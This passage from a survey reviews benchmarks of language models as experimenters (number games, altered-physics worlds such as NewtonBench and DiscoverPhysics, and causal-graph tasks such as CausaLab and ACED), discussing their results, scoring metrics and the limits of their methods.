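Jhaveri and colleagues then trained models to behave this way without the instruction. They fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on tests it had proposed under Think-in-Opposites, and its success rate with plain instructions rose from 41% to 64%. The training used only number games, but it also raised the model's success rate on a blicket test from 57% to 77%, so the model had learned something more general than how to play number games. The smaller Qwen3-8B showed no clear improvement on the blicket test.

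### When a confirming test can refute a guess

In 1987 the psychologists Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha objected that a test which fits the current guess is not necessarily a sign of bias, because it too can refute the guess. Suppose the rule is "even numbers going up by two" and someone guesses "any increasing numbers". The triple 1, 2, 3 fits the guess, but it breaks the rule, so the answer is no and the guess is dead. A triple that contradicts the guess, such as 3, 2, 1, gets the "no" that the guess predicted and reveals nothing wrong with it. Wason's task is the reverse case, in which the guess is too narrow. Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026), in *FALSIFYBENCH*, set out how the useful kind of test depends on the relation between guess and rule:

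| The guess is | Tests that can refute it |
|---|---|
| narrower than the rule | only triples that contradict the guess |
| broader than the rule | only triples that fit the guess |
| partly overlapping with the rule | both kinds |

The experimenter doesn't know which row applies, so a sensible one tries both kinds of test.

Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge the objection but say they follow Wason's design because their hidden rules are generally broad. Only some of the rules are. One game starts with the triple −27, 0, 1 and has the rule "at least one odd number", which seven in eight triples satisfy. Another game starts with the same triple, but its rule is "all cube numbers", which only about one in 11,000 triples satisfies within the range they use. A model that guesses "at least one odd number" in the second game can refute its guess by testing 1, 2, 3, yet the ratio would count that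 test as confirmation. The ratio is therefore an unreliable measure of bias for any single game. The results of the two prompts are better evidence, since thinking models found more of these rules when pushed toward counterexamples.

Bertolazzi and colleagues criticize Jhaveri and colleagues for not building Klayman and Ha's distinction into their games, and build it into their own benchmark. The benchmark uses words instead of numbers, partly because models have probably read about the 2-4-6 task. The hidden rule is a broad category such as "animal", but the three starting examples come from a narrower one such as "vertebrate". One game begins with a bat, a tarsier and a seabird called a skimmer. A player will probably guess a category that is too narrow, and can then discover the mistake only by testing an example outside it, such as an insect. When Bertolazzi and colleagues classified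 the guesses, they found that overly narrow ones were the most common kind.

Bertolazzi and colleagues ran twelve models on 100 games of up to 20 turns. GPT-5.2-Chat found the rule in 75% of games, and only 27% of its tests were confirming tests, meaning tests that fitted its current guess. Among models without extended reasoning, between 66% and 82% of tests were confirming, and the best of these models solved 41% of games. Small reasoning models did worst, with GPT-5-Nano solving 12%. Each model also acted as the experimenter, answering yes or no, so wrong answers could have misled the player, but the researchers found that these errors made little difference. A higher share of confirming tests still predicted failure after they controlled for general differences between the models.

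These figures, from June 2026, show that at least one newer model mostly chooses tests that go against its own guesses. Jhaveri and colleagues' finding that every model favours confirmation comes from older models, such as GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Qwen3 family. Their more lasting result is that a short instruction can change this habit.

### Being given evidence and having to find it

In both psychological tasks, a low score could come from choosing tests badly or from reasoning badly about the results. *InductionBench* (2025) tests only the reasoning. The model receives a fixed list of text strings, each shown before and after a transformation, and has to infer the rule. In an invented example, "abab" becomes "acac" while "bbaa" stays the same, which suggests that a "b" turns into a "c" when it follows an "a". The real lists contain enough pairs, in theory, to determine the rule, so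 missing evidence can't explain a wrong answer. The models of early 2025 failed even on the simplest class of transformations. That result is old, but it shows that some models had trouble with inference even when they didn't have to choose the tests.

Wang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *AdaExploreBench*, go the other way and leave nearly all the choosing to the model. In one scenario the model is a production planner who sees eight readings, such as the remaining hours of labour and the trend in output, and picks one of four actions, from leaving the schedule alone to moving the work elsewhere. Only three of the readings matter. The hidden rule that combines them belongs to one of four families:

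- Additive rules use a weighted sum, so a high reading can make up for a low one.
- AND rules depend on the reading that comes closest to failing its condition, or fails it by most.
- OR rules depend on the reading that meets its condition best.
- Priority rules check the readings in a fixed order and stop at the first decisive one.

The model is given the four families but not told which one applies. Before each of twelve batches of decisions, it can invent up to 16 cases and test how well every action would do in each. About halfway through, the rule changes without warning. One relevant reading is replaced by another, and the effect of a different relevant reading is reversed.

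Wang and colleagues tested eight models in autumn 2026, using a scale on which random choices score 0 and perfect choices score 100. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 67, GPT-6 Sol scored 62, and Llama-3.1-8B, a much older and smaller model, scored 8. Seven of the models were also tested with a rule that stayed constant. This raised their scores by about five points on average, so most of the difficulty did not come from changes in the rule.

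In the standard version, the harness removes each batch of decisions from the model's view once it is over, and the model keeps only the cases it made up. When Wang and colleagues left the old decisions in view, scores rose by about ten points on average. Scores did not improve when they forced models to make up more cases. GPT-6 Luna's score fell from 35 to 32 when it made up 68 cases per game, up from 23. Wang and colleagues conclude that models reason well from good evidence but are poor at finding it, although they did not measure the quality of the cases directly.

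Keeping the old decisions in view improved the models' new decisions but not their account of the rule. When asked which readings mattered, the models scored about 60% on average whether or not they could see the old decisions. Old decisions resemble new ones, so the models may have improved by repeating what worked before rather than by understanding the rule better.

Models also missed changes that their own experiments had revealed. In the production game, after the rule changed, GPT-6 Sol tested two cases that differed only in the trend in output. The results showed that a rising trend now called for stronger rather than weaker action, but at the end of the game the model still reported the old direction. Across all eight models, the final reports identified 34% of the changes to the set of readings that mattered and 11% of reversals like this one.

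## Simulated worlds with altered physical laws

Tasks with blickets or number triples require no scientific knowledge, but in a test built on physics, a model may remember the law instead of inferring it. Evaluators can prevent this with an altered law, a known scientific law changed in form so that recalling the original gives the wrong answer. *NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) has 324 tasks built this way. The scores in the paper's ICLR 2026 version differ from those in the first preprint and are the ones to use.

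### How NewtonBench alters a law

Zheng and colleagues started from twelve laws, including Newton's law of gravitation, Snell's law of refraction, Hooke's law for springs and the law of radioactive decay. They changed each formula by replacing an operator, such as a multiplication sign, or a number, such as an exponent. One or two changes make an easy law, one or two more make a medium law, and another one or two make a hard law. One series for gravitation runs as follows, where *F* is the force between masses *m*₁ and *m*₂ at distance *r*:

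| Level | Law |
|---|---|
| Original | *F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*² |
| Easy | *F* = *G*′ *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*¹·⁵ |
| Medium | *F* = *G*′ (*m*₁*m*₂)² / *r*¹·⁵ |
| Hard | *F* = *G*′ (*m*₁ + *m*₂)² / *r*¹·⁵ |

Changing an exponent in a law makes its units inconsistent unless the units of a constant change too. Newton's constant *G* has units of N·m²/kg², which gives the force in newtons. If *r*² is changed to *r*¹·⁵, the new constant *G*′ needs units of N·m¹·⁵/kg² to keep the force in newtons. Every law in the benchmark contains at least one constant whose units can be adjusted in this way.

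Each of the twelve laws has three such series, which makes 108 altered laws. Each altered law appears in three settings, for a total of 324 tasks. In the simplest setting, the model chooses the inputs and reads the law's output directly. In a "simple system" or a "complex system", the reading also depends on other equations, and complex systems have more of them. For example, one hidden law gives the speed of sound *v* in a gas, but the model can only time an echo from a wall at distance *d*. It has the equation for the echo time, 2*d*/*v*, so it can calculate *v* from the measurement.

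The model has up to ten rounds, with up to 20 experiments in each. It is warned that the laws may differ from those of our universe. A formula counts as correct if it has the right form, even if the value of the constant is wrong, but an exponent of 2.02 instead of 2 makes it incorrect.

Zheng and colleagues prove that, when readings contain no error, a finite number of experiments is enough to identify every law. The proof assumes a finite list of possible forms, but the general instructions don't give the model such a list.

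### Measuring an exponent

Suppose the force follows the easy law in the table. Doubling the distance divides the force by 2¹·⁵, or 2.83, whereas under Newton's law it would divide it by 4. From forces *F*₁ and *F*₂ at distances *r*₁ and *r*₂, the exponent is

*p* = ln(*F*₁/*F*₂) / ln(*r*₂/*r*₁).

Now suppose that each reading has a random error of 5%. Two independent errors of 5% make the ratio of the forces uncertain by about 7%, so the exponent is uncertain by about

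0.07 / ln(*r*₂/*r*₁).

Doubling the distance gives a logarithm of 0.69 and an error of about 0.10 in the exponent, while increasing the distance tenfold gives a logarithm of 2.30 and an error of only about 0.03. To get the same accuracy by doubling, the experimenter would have to take each reading eleven times.

An error of 0.10 in the estimated exponent is small enough to rule out Newton's value of 2 when the true value is 1.5. Distinguishing 2.6 from *e* (about 2.72), both of which NewtonBench uses as exponents, requires a smaller error, such as 0.03.

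Measuring the force at two distances is enough to find the exponent only if the force varies as a power of the distance, and the same is true for the masses. Under the hard law, with *m*₂ fixed at 1, raising *m*₁ from 1 to 2 multiplies the force by 2.25, and raising it from 2 to 4 multiplies it by 2.78. A power law would give the same factor both times. An experimenter who stopped after the first doubling would calculate an exponent of 1.17 and have no evidence that the force doesn't follow a power law.

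A model can take good measurements and still draw the wrong conclusion. In one trace from the *r*¹·⁵ world, GPT-4.1 doubled the distance from 4 to 8 and saw the force fall by a factor of 2.83, from 3.337 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.180 × 10⁻⁵, but it still submitted Newton's inverse-square law. In another attempt, where it could run Python code, it used the code to compare its data with the inverse-square law, found a mismatch, tried 71 exponents between 0.5 and 4, and settled on 1.5.

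### Results by difficulty

GPT-5 was the best of the eleven models that Zheng and colleagues tested, with 75.9% of its formulas correct. Its scores without a code interpreter were:

| | Easy law | Medium law | Hard law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law alone | 90% | 90% | 88% |
| Simple system | 92% | 82% | 65% |
| Complex system | 73% | 63% | 40% |

GPT-5 did almost as well on hard laws as on easy ones when it could observe the law directly. Most of the difficulty came from the equations around the law. Weaker models had trouble with the laws themselves. DeepSeek-R1 scored 88% on easy laws but 37% on hard ones, even when it could observe them directly. In the hardest setting, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 17% and all the remaining models scored below 6%. The three models that do not reason at length before answering scored below 10% overall.

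Making the system more complex lowered accuracy more for some laws than for others. Averaged over the models, accuracy dropped from 68% to 3% on the law of heat transfer, but only from 60% to 45% on the speed of sound.

Running more experiments did not make up for weak reasoning. GPT-5 used an average of 29 of the 200 experiments allowed per task, while GPT-4.1 used 81 but found only 6% of the laws.

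### Noise and code interpreters

Those scores come from error-free readings. When Zheng and colleagues added random errors to GPT-5-mini's readings, even the smallest, of size 0.0001, reduced its accuracy by 12 to 16%. Larger errors reduced it further, although the submitted formulas still predicted the data about as well as before, as one would expect if their exponents were slightly wrong. A law with an exponent of 1.47 instead of 1.5 counts as a failure, even though it is only 7% off after a tenfold change in distance.

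The loss at the smallest noise level is harder to explain. If the errors are proportional to the readings, an error of 0.0001 shifts an exponent measured over a tenfold range by about 0.00006, so the data still identify the law. GPT-5-mini may have been recognizing laws by exact matches between numbers, a method that fails when the last digits are off.

The code interpreter raised the score of every model that had found fewer than 40% of the laws without it, and lowered the score of every model above that level:

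| Model | Without code | With code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 5.8% | 18.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 30.9% | 33.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.6% | 40.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 53.1% | 48.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.4% | 63.7% |
| GPT-5 | 75.9% | 73.3% |

The losses of the two best models are not much larger than the variation between repeated runs, so the evidence of harm comes mainly from the mid-ranked models, especially Gemini 2.5 Flash.

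Zheng and colleagues think weak models gain because they need help with arithmetic, while stronger ones use the code to fit formulas and settle too early on one that is nearly right. Part of their evidence, which they call only suggestive, is that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote fewer words such as "alternatively" relative to words such as "verify" when it had code available. It also ran fewer experiments, 14 per task instead of 23. Running fewer experiments can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4.1 also cut its experiments, from 81 to 31, and its score tripled. The rules of the test may have contributed to the drop in experiments, since a model can take only one action per turn and can't run both code and an experiment.

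In two traces on a heat-transfer task, Gemini 2.5 Flash worked differently with and without code. In this world, heat depends on the input *c* raised to the power 2.5. Without code, the model estimated the exponent by hand from two ratios, got 2.51 and 2.50, and submitted the correct law. With code, it tested a series of formulas with whole-number exponents and rejected them all. When its turns ran out, it submitted the textbook law *Q* = *mc*Δ*T*, which its own data had ruled out.

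### Whether altered laws are different enough

In *DiscoverPhysics*, Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026) object that NewtonBench keeps each law in its original family of formulas and specifies which quantities matter. They argue that much of real discovery consists of working out what those quantities are.

The first half of the objection is too strong, since replacing *m*₁*m*₂ with a sum, or a sine with a cosine, changes more than a parameter. But some altered laws resemble other formulas in a model's training data. One of them changes a minus sign to a plus in the Bose–Einstein distribution, which describes how particles such as photons are distributed across energy levels. The result has the form of the Fermi–Dirac distribution, which describes the same thing for electrons and appears in the same textbooks.

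Zheng and colleagues deliberately alter real physical laws, which are meant to stay relevant to science while preventing models from answering from memory. Formulas generated from scratch can't be recalled either, but they correspond to nothing in science. Three models that had to guess the altered laws without any data got none right. Zheng and colleagues also sort their laws by plausibility. Some couldn't hold in any reasonable universe, such as a law under which the heat transferred becomes infinite as the temperature difference shrinks to zero.

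The NewtonBench paper largely agrees with the second half of the objection. It says that real researchers have to devise and build the apparatus that isolates a phenomenon, whereas the benchmark supplies it.

### Worlds with hidden particles and changing forces

Wiemann and colleagues made 22 worlds of moving particles in which the model gets no hint of what kind of law to expect. They have published 11 and keep the other 11 private so that future models can't train on them. Among the public ones are:

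| World | What the model has to discover |
|---|---|
| Yukawa | the attraction dies away exponentially beyond a short range |
| Ether | a constant push in one direction, on top of a central attraction |
| Three species | particles that look alike attract with different strengths, and one kind repels |
| Dark matter | ten invisible particles exert forces too |
| Oscillator | the force alternates between attraction and repulsion over time |

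The model has up to 16 rounds of experiments. In each round, it chooses the starting positions and velocities of test particles and the times at which to take readings, which contain 5% noise. The model can propose a law and have a tool fit its constants to the data. At the end, it submits a short written explanation and a program that predicts how particles move. To pass a world, the model needs accurate predictions and an explanation that another language model, using an expert's marking guide, scores at least 0.9 out of 1.

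Each model attempted every world five times:

| Model | Worlds passed per attempt | Worlds passed at least once in five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 26% | 11 of 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 22% | 8 of 22 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 5% | 2 of 22 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3% | 2 of 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 2 of 22 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1% | 1 of 22 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1% | 1 of 22 |

Four other models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, passed none of the worlds. Wiemann and colleagues say in their summary that the strongest agents pass half of the worlds, but only Opus 4.7 did so, and only with five attempts. The pass rate per attempt is more useful, because someone studying an unknown system would have no marking guide to show which of five answers was right. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 ran at their default settings, so more reasoning effort might have raised their scores.

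### Chosen and random experiments

Wiemann and colleagues tested whether the models chose their experiments well by running a second version in which a program picked the particles' starting conditions at random. The model still saw all the results and proposed laws as before, so a difference in scores between the two versions comes from the choice of experiments. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 did better with their own experiments than with random ones, while the open-weight models did about as well with either.

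Opus 4.7 also gained more from extra rounds. Its pass rate and explanations kept improving up to 16 rounds, while GPT-5.5's stopped improving after four, although GPT-5.5's predictions continued to grow more accurate. Wiemann and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.5 tends to settle on a law early and then adjust the numbers in it. Both models chose better experiments than random selection did, but this is a low standard because it doesn't show how far they fell short of the best possible choices. GX-Chen and colleagues could measure that gap for blickets with their information-gain program.

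Two attempts by Opus 4.7 at the oscillator world show how much the timing of readings can matter. The force is proportional to cos(π*t*/2), where *t* is the time, so it reverses completely after two time units. In the successful attempt, the model noticed that velocities rose and fell, took readings over a longer period, and worked out that the force changed with time. In the other attempt, it guessed early that the force was constant in time and fell as 1/*r*, then took its readings at ever shorter times. At *t* = 0.1 the true force is about 1% weaker than at the start, a difference well within the noise. All the readings agreed with the wrong law, and the model submitted it after five of its 16 rounds.

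Noise harmed performance less here than in NewtonBench, at least in some worlds. In the Ether world, which has 26 particles, Opus 4.7 still gave good explanations at 50% noise. In one trace, after two identical experiments gave very different positions, it identified measurement error as a possible cause and planned repeated runs to average the results. In the Yukawa world, which has only two particles, the quality of explanations collapsed once noise exceeded 20%.

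### Where the strongest models failed

Wiemann and colleagues had Opus 4.7 read the record of every attempt on the public worlds that produced inaccurate predictions, 30 of its own and 20 of GPT-5.5's, and identify the main cause of each failure. They acknowledge that using a model to diagnose its own failures is a weakness, and they have released the diagnoses for others to check.

| Main cause of failure | Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
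|---|---|---|
| Never considered the right kind of law | 6 | 9 |
| Ran no experiment that would separate rival laws | 8 | 1 |
| Program broke down when particles came very close | 2 | 8 |
| Program did not match the model's own reasoning | 5 | 0 |
| Dismissed a real effect as noise | 4 | 0 |
| Stopped experimenting at the wrong time | 3 | 0 |
| Ignored warning signs from the fitting tool | 2 | 2 |

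The paper attributes failure mainly to too little experimentation, but these counts support that only for Opus 4.7, and only partly. GPT-5.5's largest problem was the set of hypotheses it considered. Its second largest problem had little to do with discovery. In four of its five attempts at the world with an ordinary inverse-square attraction, it found the right law but then failed a test in which a particle flew straight through the centre, where the formula becomes infinite.

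Neither model ever proposed invisible particles in the dark-matter world, although dark matter is among the best-known ideas in modern physics. In one attempt, Opus 4.7 measured an acceleration 6.7 times larger than the visible particles could explain and attributed this to noise and chaotic motion. Having read about an idea was evidently not enough for the model to think of it when it would have explained the data. Most of the worlds are based on known physics, as in NewtonBench, but the model still has to work out which part of physics applies.

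### Other designs and newer models

An earlier benchmark, *Gravity-Bench-v1* (Koblischke, Jang and colleagues, 2025), simulates two bodies moving under gravity, in some cases with physics unlike our own. According to *MaD Physics* (2026), the agent has a limited budget of observations and must then answer a question with a number or with true or false. The test was difficult for the AI agents of early 2025. These answers are easy to mark, but the agent can answer correctly without stating a law, and a guess at a true-or-false question is right half the time. *MaD Physics* itself covers three areas of physics and makes the agent weigh the quality of an observation against how much of the budget it uses. In the exponent example, that would mean choosing between one precise reading and several rough ones.

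Every law in NewtonBench has been altered, so a model can safely assume that the textbook law is wrong. In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026), that assumption fails in the first scene, a room with three balls, a grey tile and ordinary physics. Each of the 14 other scenes changes one law of that room. The first scene shows whether a model reports strange physics where there is none, an error that NewtonBench cannot detect.

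The strongest models in these results are GPT-5 (2025) on NewtonBench, and Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 (2026) on DiscoverPhysics. More capable models have come out since, so 40% on NewtonBench's hardest tasks and half of the DiscoverPhysics worlds are not limits on what models can do now. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, November 2026) tested three newer but lighter models on both benchmarks: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Muse-Glimmer-30B. When Flash-Lite failed on NewtonBench, the most common reason was a claim that its own data did not support. In about a quarter of the failures, it recognized that the evidence conflicted with its hypothesis but kept the hypothesis.

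Yu and colleagues then used a different harness, which records every hypothesis and the results for and against it, has the model choose among four candidates whenever it proposes a law, and makes it review the whole record before submitting. With the same models and the same number of experiments, this raised accuracy on NewtonBench by up to 20% relative to the best of three other harnesses, and it cut prediction error on DiscoverPhysics by up to 94%. Scores from different harnesses therefore can't be compared as if they measured the models alone.

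## Simulated systems with a hidden causal graph

Unlike NewtonBench and DiscoverPhysics, which hide a formula, some tests hide a causal graph, and the model has to work out which variables affect which. A proposed graph can be partly right in several ways, so its score depends on how evaluators count the errors.

### Marking a proposed graph

Suppose the true graph for a crystal is

radiation → temperature → frequency,

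and three models each get one arrow wrong:

| Proposed graph | Error | Precision | Recall | F1 | SHD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true graph plus radiation → frequency | extra arrow | 2/3 | 1 | 0.80 | 1 |
| temperature → frequency only | missing arrow | 1 | 1/2 | 0.67 | 1 |
| radiation ← temperature → frequency | reversed arrow | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.50 | 1 or 2 |

Precision is the share of proposed arrows that are right, and recall is the share of true arrows that the model proposed. F1 combines them:

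F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The structural Hamming distance (SHD) is the number of extra, missing and reversed arrows, so lower is better. CausaLab counts a reversed arrow as one error, while *CausalGrade* (2026) counts it as two.

Some of these errors do more harm than others. Each graph makes six yes-or-no predictions about whether setting one variable would change another. The graph with the extra arrow gets all six right, the one with the missing arrow gets two wrong, and the one with the reversed arrow gets three wrong. *Structural Intervention Distance (SID) for Evaluating Causal Graphs* (Peters and Bühlmann, 2013) gives an example with five variables and 20 predictions. An extra arrow makes none of them wrong and a reversed arrow can make eight wrong, although both graphs have an SHD of 1. The extra arrow is harmless only if there is enough data to estimate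 its strength as zero.

Guessing can also earn a fair F1 when the true graph has many arrows. Imagine a guesser who puts the variables in random order and draws an arrow from each one to every later one. On average, half of the true arrows will be among them. If the true graph has *k* arrows and there are *M* pairs of variables, the guesser's average F1 is

*k* / (*M* + *k*).

CausaLab's four-variable graphs average 4.54 of six possible arrows, so this guesser would score about 0.43. *Nonasymptotic causal structure learning in generalized linear DAGs with continuous optimization* (2026) compares the proposed graph with a random one that has the same number of arrows, because drawing very few or very many arrows can by itself improve some scores.

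### Predicting the crystal without the whole graph

In CausaLab, Yang and colleagues score the model's prediction of the second crystal's frequency separately from its graph. The table shows their results for GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort and for GPT-5-mini, with the guesser's F1 worked out from the average number of arrows:

| Variables | GPT-5.2: frequency right | GPT-5.2: F1 | GPT-5-mini: frequency right | GPT-5-mini: F1 | Guesser: F1 |
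|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 1.00 | 90% | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 94% | 0.96 | 48% | 0.79 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 92% | 0.91 | 18% | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| 6 | 80% | 0.84 | 24% | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| 7 | 64% | 0.75 | 16% | 0.52 | 0.33 |

With five variables, GPT-5-mini found most of the graph but seldom predicted the frequency correctly, which also requires the right numbers in the equation. When Yang and colleagues kept the four-variable graphs but made the equations quadratic, the model's share of correct predictions fell from 48% to 24%, while its F1 fell only from 0.79 to 0.74.

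A model can also predict well while missing most of the graph. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 twenty earlier records of six-variable crystals but let it run no experiments. It predicted 92% of the frequencies correctly, but its F1 for the graph was only 0.47. The arrows it reported were all correct and included every arrow into the frequency, but they made up only 32% of the arrows in the graph.

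GPT-5.2 didn't need the missing arrows to predict the second crystal's frequency, because it could see all the crystal's other properties and needed only the equation for the frequency. For example, if radiation warms the crystal and temperature raises the frequency, the temperature reading already includes the warming. Yang and colleagues present this result as a gap between predicting the frequency and recovering the mechanism. That is fair, but GPT-5.2's account was incomplete rather than wrong, and observation alone often cannot determine the direction of the arrows it left out.

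Experiments helped GPT-5.2 find many of those arrows. With five records and no experiments, it had an F1 of 0.47 and predicted 90% of the frequencies correctly. Adding 20 interventions raised its F1 to 0.80, but it then predicted only 80% of the frequencies correctly. That drop could be due to chance, since each setting had at most 50 attempts.

Low graph scores in the experiments-only setting may reflect poor record-keeping more than poor discovery. With four variables, three interventions and no earlier records, GPT-5.2 predicted every frequency correctly, yet its F1 for the arrows into the frequency was 0.32. It could hardly have predicted them all without a correct equation, so it probably worked one out and didn't enter it in the required record.

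Successful and failed attempts both left about half the interventions unused, although Yang and colleagues attribute many failures to stopping too early. A clearer difference is that failed attempts often ended with a hypothesis that contradicted the model's own data. Requiring GPT-5-mini to check its hypothesis against the data before answering raised its success with four variables from 48% to 60%. That is about six more successes in 50 attempts, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

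### When the graph is the whole answer

In *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark*, Deb, Shah and Krishnan (2026) ask the model for the causal graph, so it can't succeed by fitting one equation. Each system has four to seven variables and noisy readings. The model gets 15 to 50 observations and may make only a few interventions, each of which fixes one variable and returns 10 to 25 new samples.

They compare models with PC, a standard program that tests which variables remain related once others are taken into account. It then directs the arrows that this pattern settles. A simple added rule spends the interventions on variables whose arrows still lack a direction. All methods faced the same 48 systems:

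| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | SHD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC with interventions | 67% | 33% | 43% | 4.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35% | 30% | 32% | 7.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 36% | 19% | 23% | 9.3 |
| Random graph | 35% | 25% | 24% | 8.2 |

GPT-5.4 did no better than the random graph. Both models proposed so many wrong arrows that their SHD was worse than that of a blank answer, which would score 6.8, the average number of arrows in these systems. A blank answer has an F1 of zero, however, so neither measure is enough alone.

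The interventions contained useful information, since they raised PC's F1 from 14% to 43%. But GPT-5.4 scored 23% with or without them, and Sonnet 4.6 fell from 36% to 32% with them. Noise may partly explain why experiments helped less here than in CausaLab, where the standard readings are exact. With noisy data, a model has to decide whether a shift in an average is real before adding an arrow to its graph.

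### Diagnosing a system that has gone wrong

*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can use causal knowledge, rather than whether they can draw a full graph. A program sets the causal model, calculates the result of every experiment and works out the correct answers. Language is used only for the names, units and description of a setting, such as a greenhouse or a hospital ward. In the repair tasks, the program assigns causal roles to the names at random, so a language model can't rely on what it already knows about the setting.

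In ACED-REPAIR, a system's output has dropped and the model has 15 experiments to find a fix. The model can read 26 signals and set about 25 controls, but it cannot directly set the signals or the hidden cause. In one example, a greenhouse receives about 12 pulses of irrigation a day, when the best rate is about 26. The wrong rate causes a hidden micronutrient shortage that damages the leaves. Soil moisture correlates with yield only because of a hidden difference between groups of plants, so changing it would not help.

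Chen and colleagues simulate the recommended fix and calculate

benefit = (result with the fix − result with no change) / (best result − result with no change).

A fix passes if it scores 0.9 or above. Irrigating at the best rate raises the greenhouse's yield from about 690 to 1,040 grams per square metre per week, so a passing fix would have to achieve 90% of that gain, for a yield of about 1,005. The model must also identify the misleading correlations and a signal that marks the hidden cause, and say whether each effective control helps or harms. The benchmark accepts an attempt only if both the fix and this explanation pass.

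GPT-6 Astra's attempts passed 43% of the time, GPT-6.1 Sol's 32% and Claude Opus 5.5's 17%, averaged over three runs on 54 systems. Sol's three runs ranged from 22% to 43%, so its gap from Astra is uncertain. Chen and colleagues also recorded how far each attempt got, shown here for each model's first run:

| Model | Tested an effective control by itself | Ran a working fix | Recommended a working fix | Also explained the cause |
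|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 94% | 50% | 50% | 41% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91% | 44% | 50% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59% | 39% | 39% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57% | 6% | 2% | 2% |
| All 12 models | 55% | 20% | 20% | 11% |

When models tried a working fix, they recommended it 95% of the time. In most failures, they never tried one. Opus 5.5 often never tested an effective control in isolation. The GPT-6 models usually did, but then missed the right dose or a second control that the fix also needed. No model repaired more than 6% of the systems with two independent causes.

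A working fix doesn't prove that the model understood the cause. Only 55% of the working fixes came with a correct explanation. A simple program that ranked the controls by their correlation with the output and tested the top three repaired 53% of all 540 systems, compared with 37% for Opus 5.5. The program gave no good explanation of the cause, and it repaired none of the systems with two independent causes.

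ACED-QUERY gives the model its question in advance. The model might have to list everything that affects a variable, or choose an action that helps one outcome without harming another. It can request observations or interventions, but some variables are marked as impossible to set, and it has only four turns. In one task, a wider panel of screening tests raised early detection of a disorder from 64.5% to 88.6% without increasing the burden of false alarms, and a model could be confident in choosing that panel only after checking both outcomes.

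Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 90% on ACED-QUERY's main tasks in its best setup, although it repaired almost nothing in ACED-REPAIR. GPT-6 Astra reached only 77%. Being told what to compare evidently removes much of the difficulty for some models. However, some correct answers are easy to guess. The answer to seven of the ten list questions is "none", and models that saw no data still scored between 38% and 58% on a larger set of similar tasks.

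Models also misused evidence in ACED-QUERY. With no turn limit, 35% of the attempts that ended in a wrong answer had already produced strong evidence for the right one. A language model judged which evidence was strong, and its judgments matched a human's on about 85% of a small sample.

### An argument that models must fail

Several of these failures might have a common cause. Roy and Parbhoo (2026), in *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*, argue that the usual ways of training and prompting language models prevent them from separating graphs that produce similar observations. Their theorem concerns the scores that a model gives to a right and a wrong answer. The difference is at most

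*Bκ*√(2*δ*),

where *δ* measures how different the two answers look to the model, *κ* limits the size of its internal features, and *B* limits how strongly it responds to them. They estimate that *δ* shrinks with the square of the number of variables, so doubling the variables halves the largest possible difference.

The theorem assumes that training hardly changes the model's internal features, which may not be true of a large model. It also doesn't limit accuracy, since a model can choose the right answer by a tiny margin. Roy and Parbhoo cite a fine-tuned LLaMA-7B that reached an F1 of 92% on their main test, Corr2Cause, in which a model reads a list of correlations and decides whether a causal claim holds in every graph that fits them.

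Their remedy takes the final decision away from the model. The model proposes candidate graphs, and a program repeatedly picks the most informative question of the form "would this variable change if we set that one?" The model answers each question, and the program uses the answer to update the probability of each graph. With this method, GLM-5.1's F1 on Corr2Cause rose from 34% to 93%.

Nobody runs an experiment, though. The same model answers the questions about interventions from the same list of correlations, so its answers can't add information about the system. If the list fits both a chain and a fork, it doesn't determine what an intervention would do. The method may well help a model reason about the text, but it can't replace an intervention. Roy and Parbhoo say that the chain and the fork in their own example have identical descriptions but require opposite answers, which is impossible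 in a test of what holds in every graph that fits the description.

The paper's guarantee of fast convergence is also wrong as stated. With eight candidate graphs and a model that answers 99% of questions correctly, the formula gives at least a 92% chance of identifying the right graph after one question. But a yes-or-no answer can only divide the eight candidates into two groups, so if all eight are equally likely at the start, the chance of picking the right one is at most 25%. The proof wrongly assumes that each question separates the true graph from all the other candidates at once.

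A second experiment extends the test to between 7 and 24 variables. GLM-5.1 with the program scored 83% in one table and 86% in another, compared with 52% for a smaller fine-tuned model. These scores are hard to interpret because the paper is inconsistent about the correct answers. It describes every test item as having the answer "no", which would let a program that always answered "no" score 100%, but its table of the dataset lists many items with the answer "yes".

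In *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)*, Cooper and Velasquez (2026) trained a small language model to choose which interventions to run on a simulated system. On five variables, its median error was 0.61, compared with 1.99 for a program that estimated information gain. But their method starts from the correct graph and learns only the equations.

Roy and Parbhoo's explanation fits the CausaLab results only loosely. GPT-5.2's scores fall as variables are added, and interventions improve its graphs, but larger systems also have more arrows to find, and interventions would help any experimenter. The theorem explains even less of the results on ACED-REPAIR, where models can run up to 15 interventions in the simulator and often fail because they never try the right control, dose or combination.

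Their idea of tracking the evidence outside the model has better support. In ACED-REPAIR, the model normally sees only its latest result and its own notes, although it can analyze the stored data with code. When Chen and colleagues showed GPT-6 Astra the full history instead, the share of its attempts that were accepted rose from 41% to 56%, but GPT-6.1 Sol did not improve.

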